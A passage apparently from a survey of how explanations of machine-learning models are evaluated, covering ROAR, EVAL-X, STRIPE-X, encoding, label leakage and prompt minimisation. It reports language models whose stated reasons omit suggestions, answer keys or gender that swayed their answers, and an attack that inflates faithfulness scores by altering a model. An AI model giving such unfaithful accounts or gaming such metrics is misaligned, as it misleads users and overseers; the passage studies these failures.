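
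A less obvious problem is that ROAR gives better scores to blurry explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph at random, neither of which depends on the model. The retrained model was right 71 percent of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28 percent of the time when they removed one solid rectangle, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill in what was missing.

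They then blurred the score maps of existing methods before running ROAR. A blur that uses only the map can't add information about the model, according to the data processing inequality. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although ROAD is a later variant intended to reduce such side effects. A higher ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that one method explains the model better than another, especially if one selects single pixels and the other whole regions.

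### A formal definition of encoding

None of these measures was built to find encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a precise condition. For a subset $S$, let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly $S$ and 0 otherwise. A method encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

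$$y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The condition holds when someone who already knows the values in $S$ would learn more about the label by finding out that the selector chose $S$. This matches the condition for label leakage that Oosterhuis and colleagues gave in the same year.

A method encodes only if the values in $S$ leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose $S$, and the choice carries further information about the label. A selector that always shows the same features fails the first condition, and one that picks features at random, independently of everything else, fails the second. Neither encodes, but either may still give poor explanations.

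Puli and colleagues use the definition to grade the tests. A test is a weak detector if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It is a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every explanation that does.

Their running example has three fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label $y$ copies $a$ if $c = 1$ and copies $b$ if $c = 0$, and the copy is correct 90 percent of the time. A selector that shows only the copied bit encodes. If it shows $a = 1$, the value alone gives a 70 percent probability that $y = 1$, since $y$ copies $a$ half the time and is otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the selector's choice of $a$ reveals that $c = 1$, which raises the probability to 90 percent.

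ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score because $c$ and the other bit together carry no information about the label once the copied bit is removed. The control-flow feature $c$ is useless without the bit it points to, so ROAR can't detect that the explanation left out $c$ and is not even a weak detector.

Puli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about FRESH, but they describe it as a score for how well the unselected text predicts the label. In the original FRESH, the final classifier is trained and tested only on the selected text, so their proof covers a different test. The conclusion still holds for the original, because a classifier that receives only the copied bit's value can output that value as its prediction and be right 90 percent of the time, which is the best accuracy possible with all three bits.

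### Why EVAL-X can prefer an encoding explanation

EVAL-X does better because its evaluator trains on random subsets, so it can't learn to infer the label from the selector's choice of subset. Its score is the average of $\log q(y \mid x_S)$, the log-probability of the label given only the values shown. An explanation gets the highest possible score only if those values predict the label as well as the full input does. The choice of subset then adds no further information about the label, so the explanation can't be encoding, which makes EVAL-X a weak detector of encoding.

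The guarantee is of little use when explanations have to be short, because a short explanation may be unable to reach the highest score. In the example, showing only the copied bit gives

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

because the evaluator gives the shown value a probability of 0.7, and the label matches it 90 percent of the time. (Scores that use natural logarithms are in units called nats.) Always showing $a$ gives the same evaluator probabilities, but now the label matches only 70 percent of the time:

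$$0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.61$$

Showing both $c$ and the copied bit gives the maximum score, $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$. EVAL-X therefore ranks this complete explanation first, but it ranks the encoding explanation above the non-encoding one that always shows $a$. If only one feature is allowed, the encoding explanation scores highest.

Reporting the evaluator's accuracy instead of its log-probability makes the order even less informative, because the evaluator is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the explanation includes $c$. This is why BASE-X lost almost no evaluator accuracy by leaving out control-flow features.

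STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S)\bigr]$$

The penalty $\phi$ is the average amount of information that the choice of subset gives about the label, beyond the values shown. Suppose the selector shows $a = 1$. Given only that value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, so the uncertainty is 0.611 nats. If we also know whether the selector chose $a$, we know $c$. The probability is then either 0.9 or 0.5, which are equally likely, and the average uncertainty is $(0.325 + 0.693)/2 = 0.509$ nats. The penalty is the difference, 0.102 nats, and it is the same for every value of the copied bit.

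Puli and colleagues use a weight $\alpha$ of 20, which changes the ranking as follows:

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Penalty $\phi$ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the copied bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The copied bit only | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The first explanation has no penalty because it reveals $c$, which determines the subset the selector chose. The fourth is useless but does not encode. Its score equals that of a guess that ignores the input, and no explanation that avoids encoding can score lower. An exact STRIPE-X score below this floor therefore proves encoding. In this example, any weight above about 2.5 would push the encoding explanation below the floor.

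The weight needed depends on how much an explanation encodes, so no fixed weight catches every explanation that encodes. For example, a selector that normally shows $c$ and the copied bit, but leaves out $c$ on a random 1 percent of inputs, encodes with a penalty of only about 0.000006. The weight would have to be nearly 50,000 before this selector ranked below one that always shows $a$. Few users would want the ranking that strong detection requires, in which even a worthless explanation that never encodes beats an excellent one that rarely does.

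### Dogs, cats and a coloured patch

To test the measures on real images, Puli and colleagues built pictures from four patches. The two on the left are coloured, and the two on the right each show a dog or a cat. The label is the animal at the top right if the top left patch is blue, and the animal at the bottom right if it is red. They scored two explanations that don't encode and three that do. ROAR here is the retrained model's loss, so higher is better in every column.

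| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The animal that the colour points to | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch whose own prediction best fits the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A coloured patch whose position signals the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

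ROAR gives the same top score to three explanations, two of which are encoding. It scores the position code lower because the retrained model can infer the label from which features were removed. EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but scores two encoding explanations above the constant one, which is non-encoding. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations at the top.

If every animal were easy to recognise, the true penalty for showing the animal without the colour would be about 0.22 nats, but the scores in the table imply an estimate of only 0.023. With that estimate, a weight of 5 instead of 20 would have given this explanation a score of about −0.53, better than the honest one's −0.61. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated the cases they already knew, but a user with an unfamiliar dataset has no known cases to check the weight against.

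The low estimate comes from how STRIPE-X measures the penalty. It trains a network to predict which subset the selector chose, with and without the label as an extra input, and treats any improvement from the label as a sign of encoding. If the network fails to learn the connection between the label and the chosen subset, STRIPE-X doesn't detect the encoding.

REAL-X, whose selector optimises the same objective that EVAL-X measures, also failed this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it selected a patch showing the animal but not the colour for every image. On a synthetic problem much like the three-bit example, with a limit of one feature, it also left out the control-flow feature for at least 80 percent of inputs. Puli and colleagues solved the synthetic problem by trying every subset, so poor training can't explain that result. The objective itself favours encoding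 when the limit leaves no room for the control-flow feature. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because REAL-X had no such limit in them.

### Explanations of one class

An explanation can also score too high because it leaves out evidence against the label. SHAP, LIME and many gradient methods explain one class at a time, and they rank a feature that lowers the probability of that class near the bottom. If the researcher explains the true label, the top features will favour that label.

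Suppose one test result makes an illness 80 percent likely, another makes it 20 percent likely, and the two together make it 50 percent likely. With both results, the evaluator gives the true label a probability of 0.5, for a log-probability score of −0.69. If the explanation shows only the result that supports the true label, the probability is 0.8 for sick and healthy patients alike, and the score rises to −0.22. Part of the input appears to predict the label better than the whole only because the explanation used the label to choose which result to show.

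Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage. In their example, a discharge note contains the words "denies chest pain". The patient has a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital, but if the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance seems to be 80 percent.

They tested ten methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when the class-specific methods explained the true label, many of them selected subsets of features that scored higher than the full input. Explaining the predicted label instead removes the leak on average, because the prediction contains only information from the input. But this kind of explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes may miss the evidence against the prediction.

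Their remedy is to value a subset by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all the classes:

$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(y \mid x)\ \|\ q(y \mid x_S)\bigr)$$

In this game, a feature's Shapley value is higher when the feature brings the prediction closer to the full prediction, even if that lowers the confidence. Showing either of the two test results alone would move the probability away from 50 percent, so it would count as a loss.

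In theory, the ranking with the best possible iAUC is of this kind, but the results were mixed in practice, even when every method explained the predicted label. REAL-X had the highest score on the heart recordings, at −0.068, but Grad-CAM, a class-specific method, was only 0.001 behind. A fast version of the new Shapley values scored highest on the retinal images, where REAL-X was second to last. On the discharge notes, LIME and a class-specific version of SHAP came first. The results may differ from the theory because neither of the new methods optimises the curve directly.

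### When the evaluator is wrong

Two of the new methods also scored slightly above the full input, which their theory rules out, so Jethani and colleagues use this excess to gauge the evaluator's error. An evaluator may do better on subsets of some sizes than on others. The class-specific methods exceeded the full input by more, so evaluator error alone probably doesn't explain their higher scores, but a single curve can't separate this error from other causes.

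A selector that exploits such errors can get a perfect score from EVAL-X by selecting only noise. In another example from Puli and colleagues, the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and the input also includes two noise features. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 1 whenever it receives only the first noise feature, and 0 whenever it receives only the second. A selector can then work out the label from the two bits and show the evaluator whichever noise feature leads it to predict that label.

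Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did something similar on film reviews. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. When they could query the evaluator, they needed only one word per review, which could be any word that led the evaluator to the label they wanted to signal. Without that access, they picked the words in the review that occur most disproportionately with the model's predicted label in the training data. The evaluator reached 83.7 percent accuracy with ten such words and 92.4 percent with a hundred, compared with 92.5 percent for the model on the full text.

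The second trick is more ambiguous than the first. Words that occur mostly in positive reviews are evidence of a positive review, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as predictive of the label. The explanation is still misleading about the model, because the method selects words without testing which ones the model used, and it omits any words that suggest a negative review. EVAL-X was not designed to detect either fault.

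### Raising the ERASER scores

The ERASER measures proved just as easy to inflate. A review with a tenth of its words missing looks different from a complete one, and so does a list of the missing words. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish the three cases and put it in front of the original model. If the text is complete, the original model predicts as usual. Otherwise, the system returns full confidence in the class the explanation words were chosen for if it receives only those words, and zero confidence in that class if they are missing.

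On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations themselves and the accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same. Random words also scored well on a measure that subtracts the model's confidence given only the remaining words from its confidence given only the explanation words. This difference can be at most 1, and for random words it rose from −0.05 to 0.77, about twice the 0.37 that LIME achieved with the unaltered model. The detector sometimes mistook a complete text for a partial one, which lowered task performance by up to 1.5 points on two of the five datasets.

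This attack changes the model, so it doesn't affect comparisons of explanation methods on a single untampered model. It matters when developers report their own models' scores, as on a leaderboard. An honest developer could even produce such a model by accident if training rewards good scores on masked text, which the measures use but users never send.

### What recent papers measure

No single test is standard in papers from 2025 and 2026. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, separates three qualities: faithfulness to the model's computation, plausibility to human readers, and usefulness for a task. It argues that no single measure covers all three. Two of its chapters, published in 2025 and 2026, propose frameworks for evaluating highlighted words on several properties at once.

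Papers that introduce a method tend to use a test that fits the method's goal. Hide&Seek used known features, Brinner and Zarrieß used human annotations, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* used a top-$k$ version of ERASER's sufficiency. Papers on subsets proved sufficient mainly report size and running time, because the proof already establishes sufficiency. Song and colleagues still count ROAR among the widely used benchmarks in the 2026 version of their paper.

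The risk that encoding poses to these results depends on which model checks the subset. A position code is useless with an existing model that never trained with the selector, because that model hasn't learned the code. The risk is greater when the model under test also learned from the selector's masks. This is the case in sufficient subset training, so its network could in principle learn to recognise a class from the pattern of masked pixels. The high share of subsets that preserve its predictions doesn't rule this out. An evaluator trained separately on random masks would be a useful second check, provided that the subsets aren't so small that its own errors dominate.

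## Do these methods work on language models?

Most of the models discussed so far take a short input and choose from a few labels. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes a prompt that can be many thousands of words long and writes text in reply. A sufficient subset is still a part of the prompt that is enough to produce the same output, but it is harder to find and define.

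The search takes many runs of the model when prompts are long. The hospital records in *TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) take up 3,938 tokens (words or pieces of words) when written out as text. Backward search over single tokens, as in SIS, would need about 7.8 million runs for one such record. Using sentences as features greatly reduces this number. One set of conversations in *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces where an AI agent's replies come from, has a median of 77 sentences, so the same search would take about 3,000 runs for a conversation of that length.

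Language models also follow instructions, and an instruction can change the role of words far away from it. If a prompt begins with "Ignore any review written before 2020", that sentence determines which later passages matter. Jointly trained selectors often leave out such control-flow features.

### What counts as the same answer

Short factual answers are the easiest to compare. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that the system looks up. The paper accepts an answer that matches the reference or a listed alias, so "New York City" counts as "New York". For questions the system got wrong, it tests whether adding missing evidence, deleting irrelevant passages, or doing both would correct the answer. These tests look for a contrastive change to the context, but the same matching rule could test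 whether a few passages are enough to preserve an answer.

Longer answers need a looser comparison, such as a similarity score or a second language model that judges whether two answers agree. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead measures how likely the model is to produce the original answer when parts of the prompt are missing.

Another option is to explain one token at a time. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length as the shortest run of the most recent tokens from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and confidently. Finding this run takes little compute because the candidates differ only in length. But a run that includes an instruction at the top of the prompt must also include everything after it. Explaining single tokens can also understate how much of the prompt the whole answer depends on. For example, once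 a model has written "New", it may need very little of the prompt to continue with "York".

The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the full prompt gives a particular answer 80 percent of the time, a subset that gives it 80 percent of the time has preserved the model's behaviour for that answer. Checking this means running both prompts repeatedly, which adds to the computation the search requires.

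### Cutting a prompt down

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) searches for a minimal prompt with delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. The algorithm divides the prompt into two pieces and tests whether either is enough alone. If neither is, it tries removing each piece in turn, and if that fails too, it divides the prompt into smaller pieces. Suppose a prompt has eight lines and the model needs lines 3 and 7. Both halves fail, so the algorithm tries pairs of lines. It can remove lines 1 and 2, then 5 and 6, and finally 4 and 8 one at a time.

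The search stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the subset insufficient. As with SIS, the result is not always subset-minimal. The search is fast when large pieces can be removed at once, but in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of pieces.

The 1,749-character prompt in their experiment teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical expressions. It contains a worked example that breaks each request into numbered constraints, such as "takes a list of numbers as input". A shortened prompt passes if, on two test inputs, the model produces the same expressions as it does with the full prompt, and does so again when they repeat both tests. Each pass therefore takes at least four model runs.

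The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. The search removed 65 percent of the characters on average, ranging from 38 percent for Mistral Small 24B to 87 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. It removed 73 percent of the text that explained how consecutive requests were related, but only 43 percent of the labels that identified the requests.

Shortened prompts that had passed twice did not always work again. In ten new runs with the randomness set to zero, four of the six models reproduced the original output every time, but Mistral Small 24B produced one of the required expressions in only one run. The shortened prompts often worked on other models too, and with the same setting, 22 of the 30 pairings of a prompt with a different model produced valid output, with an average accuracy of 78 percent. The prompt found for Gemma 2 9B worked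 on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7 percent, but the one for Qwen 2.5 32B produced no valid output on any of them.

These prompts are sufficient for only two test inputs, so a third input might need part of the prompt that the search removed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models needed less of the prompt, but the differences depended more on model family than on size, so the size trend is a poor guide to current models.

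Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, shorten prompts by having a language model rewrite them, so the result is no longer a subset of the original words. Their best method reduced prompts for Llama 3.1 8B to 4 percent of their length, or about five words on average. The outputs had a similarity of 0.89 to the original outputs on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. Raw BERTScores are often high even for sentences with little in common. Five words can convey the topic of a 128-word request but hardly its details, so the score may mostly reflect that both answers were about the same thing.

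Scoring sentences takes fewer runs than searching for a subset. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and, much like LIME, fits a sparse linear function to the results. *Tokengeist* notes that 64 such deletions are too few to determine the scores of 77 sentences, so the fit gives only a few sentences nonzero scores by construction. Their small number is therefore no evidence that they are enough to produce the prediction, which could be tested by running the model on those sentences alone.

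Deletion is also less informative in a long conversation, because the model's earlier replies may repeat what the user said. Removing the user's original sentence then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on what that sentence said.

### Asking the model which words mattered

A language model can also name the important words itself, which takes one extra request. The usual check is a redaction test, which Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, take from Madsen and colleagues (2024):

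1. Ask the model to classify a text.
2. In the same conversation, ask it to list the words that mattered most.
3. Replace those words with "[REDACTED]" and ask for the classification again in a new conversation.

Doi and colleagues had two versions of Tulu 2, a 2023 model based on Llama 2, explain each classification by naming one word, which was then redacted. An explanation passed if the classification changed. Across three classification tasks, this happened in only 12 to 25 percent of cases.

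These figures make the explanations look worse than they are. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the one with the largest effect. On 1,000 short posts labelled by sentiment, redacting that word changed the prediction in only 34 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. Redacting the words the models named changed it in 12 and 13 percent. The models therefore often picked the wrong word, but for about two-thirds of the posts, redacting any single word would probably not have changed the prediction.

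One reason is that the test measures whether words are necessary, so a word fails if the model can make the same prediction from the rest of the text. The model may also guess the missing word. Doi and colleagues use the example "I hate waking up early". Many readers would still guess a negative word in "I [REDACTED] waking up early".

Doi and colleagues trained the smaller model to name the word with the largest measured effect. After training, its success rate on the sentiment task rose from 12 to 30 percent, close to the highest rate possible with a single word, but its success rate on news topics fell from 25 to 20 percent.

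The matching test of sufficiency keeps only the parts of the input cited in the model's explanation and deletes the rest. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to facts instead of single words. Its motivating example comes from Matton and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 choose between two candidates for a nursing job. The model chose the woman in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations never included gender among the reasons.

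Luo and colleagues use a second language model to list the facts in a question and delete those not cited as reasons in the first model's explanation. They then give the shortened question to the first model in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the remaining facts were enough; otherwise, the original explanation left something out. They return the new answer either way, so their method mainly makes the decision fit the explanation and may not explain the original decision.

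They tested it only on questions where a hint towards one option had changed the model's answer. For each fact, they compared its effect on the answer with how often the explanations gave it as a reason. The correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. Much of this gain follows from the method's design, because it deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't mention.

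*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which doesn't require deleting anything from the prompt. Luo and colleagues used a score of this kind, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the score rose from −0.08 (the explanations slightly misled the observer) to 0.21. The choice of test matters because, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, two measures of faithfulness can differ substantially on which explanations are best.

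### "Reverse the adjectives"

Puli and colleagues tested whether a language model would identify a control-flow feature. They wrote film reviews that begin "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. Some reviews end with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending is the control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

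Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was asked for a review's sentiment about the film and a few words that were important for it. To discourage encoding, the prompt included an instruction to list all the words on which the model had based its selection. One review described a day as "resplendent" and a movie as "hollow". Llama 3 listed only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when the ending swapped the two descriptions. In more than 70 percent of the data, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

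STRIPE-X, the score that penalises encoding, was −2.78 for the model's five most common selections, far below −0.69, the lowest score possible without encoding.

A simple sufficiency test could miss this omission, because a model given only the word "hollow" would probably classify the review as negative. Randomly filling in the other adjective and the ending would reveal the omission, as with the earlier model that copies feature 2 or feature 3.

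The result comes from one older model and one artificial kind of review. The request for "a few" words may also have led Llama 3 to omit the ending, despite the instruction to include everything.

### Do current models do better?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of current models in *Did the Model Use That?*, using suggestions from the user instead of a controlling sentence. They gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions with a suggested answer and asked them to end each reply by naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. They also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They count a suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, but in at most one of the four runs without it. They count it as non-influential if the model rejects the suggested answer, or gives it in at least three of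 the four runs without the suggestion.

| Model | Names an influential suggestion | Names a non-influential suggestion | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 207 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 225 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 |

Most of the models rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often named suggestions, but it did so almost as often when they had made no difference. Wrong suggestions swayed the eight models tested first on at most 6 percent of trivia questions and 12 percent of questions about common misconceptions. But when an answer agrees with a user's own guess, the user can't tell whether the guess changed it.

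How well a model reports an influence also depends on where the information appears and how it is presented. When the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92 percent of the cases where it was influential and in none of the others. When the system prompt gave the answer in a neutral note instead, the model named the note in every influential case but also in 96 percent of the non-influential ones.

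Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own replies, with the final line corrected to match the removal test. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information. Guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.53 to 0.79 on the 1,708 questions. Telling the untrained model to name information only if its answer would change without it had little effect. Training only on user suggestions made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting the influence of search results, because it learned either to credit the user or to name nothing.

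These results cover single pieces of information. When one prompt contained two conflicting pieces, the trained model reached 0.75, and it still usually failed to name another AI's answer when that answer had been the influence.

### A mask over structured records

TEFM, a system by Hou and colleagues, trains a selector for a language model that makes predictions from structured records. An encoder first compresses each hospital admission into three codes, and the language model receives only these codes. When the task is to predict whether a patient died during their last admission, this compression shortens the input from 3,938 tokens to 35 and lowers the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 82.9 to 82.1 percent.

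The selector gives each feature of the original record a mask value between 0 and 1, and the mask multiplies the record, so the filler is zero. The conversion into codes blocks the gradient, and running the language model for every candidate mask would be slow. Hou and colleagues therefore train a small surrogate network $g$ to imitate the language model's predictions. With $E(x)$ for the encoder's output before its conversion into codes, and $z$ for the mask, the selector minimises

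$$\|E(x \odot z) - E(x)\|^2 + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(g(E(x))\ \|\ g(E(x \odot z))\bigr) + 0.1\sum_i z_i$$

The first term preserves the encoding of the record, the second the surrogate's prediction, and the third keeps the mask small. After training, the features with the highest mask values form the subset. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the language model receives codes made only from the selected features.

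| Features kept | TEFM | TEFM without the first term | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.7 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 54.9 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 60.4 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 65.0 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 65.3 |

TEFM does better than SHAP when they keep few features, but they perform equally well when they keep 20 percent or more. SHAP's scores are therefore as useful here for anyone who can read a fifth of the record.

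The mask explains the language model, and not just the surrogate, if the selected features produce the same codes as the full record. The language model then receives the same input, so the subset is sufficient for it whatever the surrogate predicts. If the codes change, only the surrogate links the mask to the prediction, and its predictions may differ from the language model's. The loss of 7 points at 5 percent shows that the codes often change. The low accuracy without the first term also suggests that the surrogate alone is unreliable.

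A disadvantage of preserving the codes is that they describe the whole admission, so the selector may keep features that matter for the compression but not for the prediction.

The accuracies in the table compare predictions with what happened to the patients, not with the language model's original predictions. Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate and still differ for many patients. To explain one patient's prediction, a user should run the language model on the masked record and check that the prediction stays the same.

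### The steps between the words

Even a subset that passes this check doesn't show how the model combined the features in it. The model gave one patient a 96 percent probability of death, and TEFM's selection included severe sepsis, a short period on a ventilator, and the drugs morphine, fentanyl and lorazepam. Hou and colleagues interpret the drugs as a sign of end-of-life care. That may be medically reasonable, but the mask doesn't show whether the model used them that way.

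Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. A subset of the prompt might contain the event and the words about the debut. It would leave out the addition that gives 2024 and the fact, absent from the prompt, that Eileen Gu won that year.

Some methods show part of this structure by scoring pairs or groups of words. Sun describes a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. A score for the pair can show that the match supports the verdict, which highlighting the name doesn't show. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a language model turn the highest-scoring sentences and phrases into a fluent explanation, with instructions not to add facts. The result is easier to read but contains no more information about the model's reasoning than the original sentences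 and phrases.

A model can also write out its steps, which would supply the missing addition in the skiing example. But Puli and colleagues warn that written reasoning can encode the answer too, and users may never see that reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the statements in its final answers stayed at 0.50.

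## Do small subsets help people understand a model?

Most methods described so far treat a smaller sufficient subset as a better explanation. Carter and colleagues, who introduced SIS, call sparsity imperative when an input has many features. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) attributes the preference to a "widely held belief" that smaller subsets are easier to interpret, and Bassan and colleagues also describe this as an assumption.

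A short explanation can still be hard to use. Subhash and colleagues define compactness by the mental effort an explanation requires, although the formulas in use mostly measure the explanation's size. They also point out that readers have different needs. A loan applicant may want a short list in which every item is right, while a scientist studying proteins may prefer a long list with some wrong items to a short one that misses something.

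### How short is too short?

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption on film reviews. The researchers trained models to classify each review from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of its words. Then 110 crowd workers read only the selected words, with ellipses in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, some tasks showed the same amount of randomly chosen text.

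When the rationales contained 10 percent of the words, the workers were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for random text. There is no sign that these short rationales helped, but the result doesn't establish that they were worse than random text, because the paper's significance test compares the labels that workers chose and not how often they were right. At 40 percent, the workers' F1 scores were 80 for negative reviews and 81 for positive ones, about ten points higher than with random text, and longer rationales added little. Most earlier work on this dataset had used 10 to 30 percent.

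The study covers one dataset and one way of selecting words. It also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a worker who understood the review could score well without learning anything about the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

A more direct test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output for new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors this way with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The models predicted people's incomes, predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answered questions about two images.

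For the income and rearrest models, the students first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and they could answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. The table lists the results for no explanations, one LIME explanation and one anchor, in that order.

| Task | Answers that were right (%) | Cases answered (%) | Seconds per case |
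|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 / 68 / 100 | 80 / 89 / 43 | 30 / 29 / 13 |
| Rearrest | 83 / 98 / 98 | 64 / 55 / 25 | 36 / 25 / 14 |
| First image | 62 / 58 / 93 | 40 / 72 / 32 | 19 / 9 / 5 |
| Second image | 68 / 76 / 99 | 31 / 54 / 27 | 14 / 11 / 4 |

Students with anchors were faster and almost always right, but they answered fewer than half of the cases. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all cases predicted correctly, which was higher with LIME on all four tasks. On the income task, students with LIME predicted about 61 percent of all cases correctly and 28 percent wrongly, while students with anchors predicted 43 percent correctly and none wrongly. Anchors are therefore the better choice when a wrong prediction would do serious harm, and LIME is the better choice when a guess is more useful than no answer.

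Anchors' advantage in precision was also less consistent after a second explanation. It disappeared on the income task (87 percent for Anchors and 90 percent for LIME) but was large on the rearrest task (96 percent and 73 percent). Only about half of the students used each method on each task, and the paper gives no margins of error for precision.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the design in two ways. They required an answer for every case, so that a method couldn't look good by leading people to skip the hard ones. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise people can do well by guessing the true label. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 students about models for film reviews and income.

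Students predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. One test used new inputs, and the other used altered versions of the explained inputs. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The first two columns group the answers by dataset, and the last two by test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
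|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

The only clear improvement is for LIME on the income data, where accuracy without explanations was about 71 percent. The 6-point gap between LIME and Anchors on that data is well within the margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the study doesn't show that scores are better than subsets. But it does remove most of the apparent evidence that subsets are better than scores, since the large advantage of Anchors in the earlier study depended on letting people decline to answer.

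People's preferences also don't establish whether small subsets help them understand a model. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. In Hase and Bansal's study, students gave LIME higher average ratings than anchors on both datasets, but the researchers found no evidence that ratings predicted whether an explanation helped. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The same caution applies to expert approval, such as the radiologists' ranking of REAL-X.

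### Showing several subsets

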